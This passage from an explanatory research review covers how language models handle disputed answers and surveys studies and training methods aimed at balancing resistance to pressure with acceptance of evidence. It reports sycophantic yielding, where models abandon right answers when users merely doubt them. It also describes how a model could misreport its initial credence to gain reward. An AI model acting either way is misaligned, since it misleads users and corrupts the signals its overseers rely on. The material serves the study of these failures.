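The measure therefore directly tests the closer-to-truth rule in its ex post form. On average over many games, it doesn't penalize a correct updater, but it can in a single game or turn. It requires less information than a reference posterior, since the researcher has to know only the right answer. The Martingale Score can be computed without knowing the right answer.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

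The results range from almost perfect updating to updates that barely follow the evidence. Newer models did better, but whether a model reasons before answering matters more than its age. Gemma 4 31B failed without reasoning and succeeded with it, on the same problems and with the same weights. With eight proteins and six experiments, computing the correct posterior means multiplying and rescaling 48 likelihoods. A model that answers immediately has to do this while producing only a few numbers. BayesBench required immediate answers, so we can't tell from its results how well a model would do on the same tasks if it could write out its working.

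Training can also help models that answer without such working. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that training a model on a Bayesian model's outputs led to near-Bayesian behaviour, while training on the true answers fell short of this.

Reasoning helps less when a model has to supply the likelihoods itself. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reasoning models and agents overreacted to experimental results much as the other models did, and none matched the best statistical method on average. Their stated beliefs agreed well with the experiments they chose, so the overreaction wasn't just exaggerated wording. The models in Potash's tests likewise became less consistent when they had to interpret words such as "usually".

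The protein worlds remove most of these difficulties. The prompt lists every possible protein, so the true one is always among the model's options. It also gives the exact error rate of each experiment, and no result is copied from another or meant to mislead. A chatbot that receives a note about Max Bruch has to estimate how often such notes are irrelevant, whether a second note comes from the same source and which other composers the user might mean. If the chatbot gets these estimates wrong, running code won't help. In the earlier example of the faulty search tool, a Python program using the model's likelihoods would have correctly calculated 0.63, but the note was worthless, so the credence should have stayed at 0.30.

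## Can a model be trained to accept good corrections and resist bad ones?

A chatbot can give up a right answer under pressure or keep a wrong one despite good evidence. Training that makes it less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong, will reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

Suppose a model faces 200 challenges to its answers on true-or-false questions. In 100 of them, a user doubts a right answer without giving a reason, and in the other 100, a user gives sound evidence against a wrong answer. If the model switches 70% of the time in both groups, it loses 70 right answers and corrects 70 wrong ones. If training lowers the rate to 30%, it loses 30 and corrects 30. It ends with 100 right answers in both cases, although a test that counted only lost answers would show an improvement. To end with more right answers, the model has to tell the two kinds of message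 apart and switch more often when the user gives evidence.

### A test of both mistakes

Ma and colleagues, who devised the examples about Brendan Canty and Max Bruch, measured both mistakes in four small open models. Each model answers a question and then receives another message. If its answer was right, the user writes "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and adds "Are you sure?" The model's rate of unsupported yielding is the share of right answers it then abandons. If its answer was wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. Its rate of rational updating is the share of wrong answers it then corrects. In a variant of the second test, the user presents the contents of the note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think".

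The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). The table gives each model's average over the four before any further training.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected, reference note | Wrong answers corrected, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
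| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the same evidence was presented as the user's opinion. Yet three of them abandoned about half or more of their right answers when a user offered no evidence.

A model can have a high rate of updating without weighing the evidence. On true-or-false questions, a model that reversed its answer after every message would score 100% on both measures. Llama 3.2 came close on EX-FEVER, where it abandoned 97% of its right answers and corrected 87% of its wrong ones.

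A model can also fail to update because it has to combine several facts to use the evidence. For example, one TruthfulQA question is about the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. According to the note given to the models, Vatican City is the smallest country, Monaco is second at 0.80 square miles, and Nauru is third at 8.1. A model has to put these facts together to conclude that the answer is Nauru. When given such notes, the models corrected just 7% to 17% of their wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

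### Training against one mistake or both

Ma and colleagues then trained the models by direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of replies and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Some pairs taught a model to keep a right answer under pressure, and others taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. The researchers trained each model on each kind of pair alone and on both together. The table shows how Llama 3.1's rates changed, in percentage points, on new questions from two of the datasets.

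| Training | Dataset | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected, note | Wrong answers corrected, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | EX-FEVER | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Resist pressure | PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Accept evidence | PopQA | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| Both | PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

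On EX-FEVER, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure prevented more good corrections than bad ones. Before training, the model abandoned 91% of its right answers and corrected 80% of its wrong ones on a separate set of EX-FEVER questions. If the new questions were similar, this training reduced those rates to about 58% and 26%. Training on both kinds of pair would have brought them to about 65% and 81%.

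Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, training to resist pressure achieved its aim in 12, but in 9 of those it made the model worse at using at least one form of evidence. Training to accept evidence achieved its aim in 13, but in 7 of those it made the model yield more to pressure. Training on both improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since all three kinds of training improved both behaviours on PopQA.

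Qwen3, which had yielded least before training, was the hardest to improve. Training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four datasets. The researchers found similar trade-offs when they trained the models to imitate only the better reply in each pair.

These counts include any decline as a trade-off, even one of half a percentage point. The combined training data was also uneven. For Llama 3.1, it contained 336 pairs about resisting pressure and 875 about accepting evidence, so a more balanced mixture might have done better.

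### Shared components

To find out why yielding and updating tend to change together, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that drive them. For each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between words), they estimated how much its response to the second message shifted the model between the right answer and a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding and the 50 that most influenced updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Two unrelated sets of that size would almost never share even one.

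The average change that pressure produced in a model's internal state also resembled the change that evidence produced. The similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that removing weights behind sycophancy also makes a model less responsive to reliable sources.

Some of this overlap may come simply from the model reading a second message and answering again, because in both cases the researchers compared its state after a second message with its state without one. A neutral second message, such as "Please repeat your answer", would help to separate this effect from those of evidence and pressure.

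The researchers also tried to separate the behaviours by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it answers. They took the direction for each behaviour and removed the part it shared with the other. After that, 10 of the 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. But the test had only 120 questions, and several of the gains were 1.3 or 1.5 percentage points, which is a single question. The largest improvement, in Gemma, came from a direction that still included the shared part.

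### When the evidence is misleading

Ma and colleagues apply pressure only when the model's answer is right and supply evidence only when it is wrong, and they say that false or conflicting evidence is outside the scope of their test. A model could therefore get a perfect score by following every reference note and ignoring every doubt. In ordinary use, such a model would be easy to deceive with a false document and would dismiss users who had noticed a real mistake but couldn't explain it.

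Misleading notes would test whether a model weighs a note against its existing beliefs. As with any other source, a model should switch to the answer a note supports only if the reliability of such notes exceeds its confidence in its own answer. If notes support the right answer to true-or-false questions 80% of the time, a model that is right 95% of the time on its own would lower its accuracy to 80% by learning to follow every note.

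Such a test would also need to account for the model's credence when scoring. Ma and colleagues score each change against the correct answer, so they count every abandoned right answer as a failure. But a model that had only guessed an obscure musician's occupation could reasonably switch when a user named another one. The best rate of yielding may therefore be above zero.

An earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), had already included arguments for wrong answers. Two small models debated trivia questions, such as which singer recorded three James Bond themes. At each turn, a model produced several alternative replies, including one that accepted the other model's claim and one that resisted it. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The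 researchers used these scores to build preference pairs, half for teaching a model to accept persuasion and half for teaching it to resist.

They trained Llama 3.1 70B on this data and tested it on new debates, half of which called for keeping a right answer and half for accepting a correction.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
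| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist bad corrections almost destroyed its ability to accept good ones, and some training runs produced models that refused to answer at all. Balanced training, which covered both behaviours, improved both. On a separate set of trivia questions, asking "Are you sure?" lowered the original model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. After balanced training, accuracy stayed at 73% when the model was asked the same question.

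Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied how, after this training, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to switch answers. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to prefer whichever answer it found more plausible, which usually helps but could lead it to reject a correct answer that it considers unlikely.

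### Rewarding accuracy after the fact

Developers can train a model without labeling each message as pressure or evidence. They can check its responses to many messages against the correct answers and reward it for accuracy. A sensible update will sometimes lead to a wrong answer and lose reward, but these errors in the reward can cancel out over many cases.

Take the earlier example in which users ask "are you sure?" after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In 1,000 conversations, a model that is right 90% of the time gives 900 right answers, and users doubt 180 of them. They also doubt 30 of its 100 wrong answers. Suppose the model reports its credence in its answer after each doubt, and developers penalize it by the Brier score. If it can't tell the doubted answers apart, it has to report the same credence, x, in all 210 cases. Its total penalty is

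180(1 − x)² + 30x²

This is lowest when x is 180 ÷ 210, or about 0.86, which is also the credence that Bayes' rule gives. The penalty pushes the credence up in the 180 cases where the answer was right and down in the 30 where it was wrong, and these effects balance at 0.86. The downward push occurs even though 0.86 was the correct credence before the outcome was known.

Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalizing uses the agent's own prior to calculate expected accuracy. Training here uses the frequencies of actual outcomes instead, so it can also correct a model's mistaken likelihoods. In the earlier example of the faulty search tool, a model trained this way could learn that notes about Bruch are worthless.

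For this to work, the training conversations have to resemble real ones. If users in training doubt only right answers, the 30 wrong cases disappear and the penalty is lowest at x = 1. The model then learns that a doubt is never a reason to reconsider. The training also has to use enough different questions that the model can't memorize the answers, because a model that did could earn the reward without learning anything about doubts.

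The reward should also depend on the model's stated credence. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it can learn which answer to give, but it gains nothing by lowering its stated credence from 0.90 to 0.86. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, rewards that change on average when 0.86 is the more accurate credence.

Rewarding a model for improving its credence, rather than for its final accuracy, would create a different problem, because the model could gain by misreporting its initial credence. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and receives no new evidence. If it honestly reports 0.9 twice, its Brier score doesn't improve. If it first reports 0 and then 0.9, its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.90 to 0.09, and it is rewarded for an update it didn't make. Developers who wanted to reward improvement would therefore also have to reward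 an honest first report.

### Forecasting and truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows program, describes an experiment with this kind of reward. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it acquired in training. In its example, someone in 1543 asks a chatbot trained on church texts whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun. An honest chatbot might say no because it believes the Pope, who disagrees with Copernicus. A truth-seeking one would consider whether astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope.

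The post considers adding that the changes in belief must be toward the truth, which would make the definition resemble the closer-to-truth rule. Its objection is that this is hard to apply in subjects such as philosophy, where no one can readily check the answers. It therefore defines truth-seeking by seven failures to avoid:

- hiding conceptual confusion
- putting acceptability before evidence
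- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- sycophancy that affects the model's reasoning
- inconsistent beliefs
- claims too vague to test

In the experiment, researchers trained a model to forecast events, using the Brier score as the reward. Its forecasts improved significantly, and more than with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) or with examples in the prompt. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Supervised fine-tuning improved the second ability less and made calibration worse.

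For questions without known answers, the researchers used another reward. They listed the considerations in a human's answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned, without penalizing it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The model became better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at judging them. Training with this reward and the Brier reward one after the other, which might have improved its judgment, worked poorly. In a third method, a model repeatedly rewrote each of its answers while looking at its answers to other questions. The rewritten answers focused less on acceptability.

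When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half of the time. Training on forecasting accuracy did make forecasts more consistent as well. But system prompts that made models more accurate at forecasting didn't tend to make them more accurate at judging academic papers.

The weak transfer between measures makes it doubtful that the success of Brier training on forecasts would extend to how a model responds when a user disputes its answer. In principle, learning to turn information into a credence includes learning to change that credence when new information arrives, but developers would probably have to include disputes with users in the training.

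### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Correct answers are not always the best training targets. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the guesses of a program that follows Bayes' rule.

In their main task, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which one the user chose. It does this five times with the same user. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's choices reveal how much each of these matters to them. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for the program, called the Bayesian Assistant, to compute an exact posterior after each choice. The researchers then tested each model on new sets of flights.

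The Bayesian Assistant chose the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and human participants from 39% to 47%. Many of the smaller models hardly improved. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

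Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained others on the flights users preferred. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B after five rounds. It also includes two tasks that weren't part of the training.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
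| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks. The gains in web shopping are especially useful because products and shoppers' preferences are too varied for anyone to build an exact Bayesian model.

The Bayesian Assistant makes mistakes, yet it is a better teacher than one that is always right. Suppose that, given a user's choices so far, there is a 60% chance that the user will prefer the first flight, 30% the second and 10% the third. The best recommendation is the first flight, and the Bayesian Assistant gives it every time. If the model is trained on correct answers instead, the second or third flight is marked as right in 40% of such cases, although the model could not have known this from what it had seen. With enough examples, the model could learn the right probabilities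 from these answers, as in the example of the doubted answers. It needs fewer examples from the Bayesian Assistant, which has already done the averaging.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* found that, on the original flight task, the Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. The researchers also used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal states, then altered those states to represent different preferences. The Bayesian-trained model correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, when cases that called for a change and cases that didn't were weighted equally. The other model did so 52% of the time, which is about chance.

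The researchers also calculated recommendations directly from the beliefs they had read from each model. These agreed with the Bayesian Assistant more often than the model's own recommendations did, by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained model and 9 points for the model trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers had therefore produced some useful beliefs that the model didn't fully use when choosing a flight.

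Bayesian teaching depends on having a suitable teacher. BayesSFT and BayesDPO compute their targets from a model's own likelihoods, which may be wrong, whereas the Bayesian Assistant has an exact model of how its simulated users choose. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users instead, the participants' choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and every system became less accurate. With these users, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

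The flight task also leaves out much of what makes a disputed answer difficult. A user choosing a flight is the best authority on their own preferences, so the model has little reason to doubt the evidence. Teaching a model when to resist a correction would require some simulated users who are mistaken, copy one another or try to mislead, and a teacher that knows how often each happens.

### Training without correct answers

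For many questions, developers have neither the correct answers nor an ideal Bayesian for the model to imitate. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that requires neither. It comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for encouraging honest survey answers.

The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, after reading a user's opinion about it. Each response also predicts how many people would answer "true". A response earns a reward for an answer that is more common than the group predicted:

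answer reward = log (actual share giving this answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose the user favours "false", and every response predicts that 70% of the group will answer "false", but only 60% do. A response that answered "false" gets log (0.60 ÷ 0.70), or −0.15. One that answered "true" gets log (0.40 ÷ 0.30), or +0.29, although it was in the minority. A second part of the reward is higher when a response's own prediction is closer to the actual shares.

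The method works because an honest answer, unlike a copied opinion, contains information about what other honest respondents think. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that in large groups an honest response earns a higher average reward than one that merely repeats the user's view. The proof assumes the responses come from Bayesian agents that share a prior and have separate private impressions of the answer. It doesn't show that training on the reward will make a model less sycophantic.

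In their main experiment, the researchers trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and asked it 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion. Training reduced the share of answers that changed when the opinion was included from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion and fell by 2 percentage points without it. A version rewarded for correct answers changed 5% of its answers, so the reward that didn't use correct answers worked about as well.

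Three other models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, showed no significant improvement on the same test. Simple training on examples with known answers reduced the share of answers SmolLM3 changed to 1%, using about one eightieth of the computation. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and one result contradicts their explanation. Rewarding only the predictions, with a reward that doesn't depend on the answer given, reduced the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points. Rewarding only the answers increased it by 24 percentage points. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, as it had during training, the model rewarded only for answers gave the same answer to almost every question, so a user's opinion rarely changed it.

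The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards a model for reporting its own view, whether or not that view is true. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the error. Their tests measure how well a model withstands opinions and repeated objections, but don't check whether it still accepts good evidence. A model that never changed its answer, whatever users said, would get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy.
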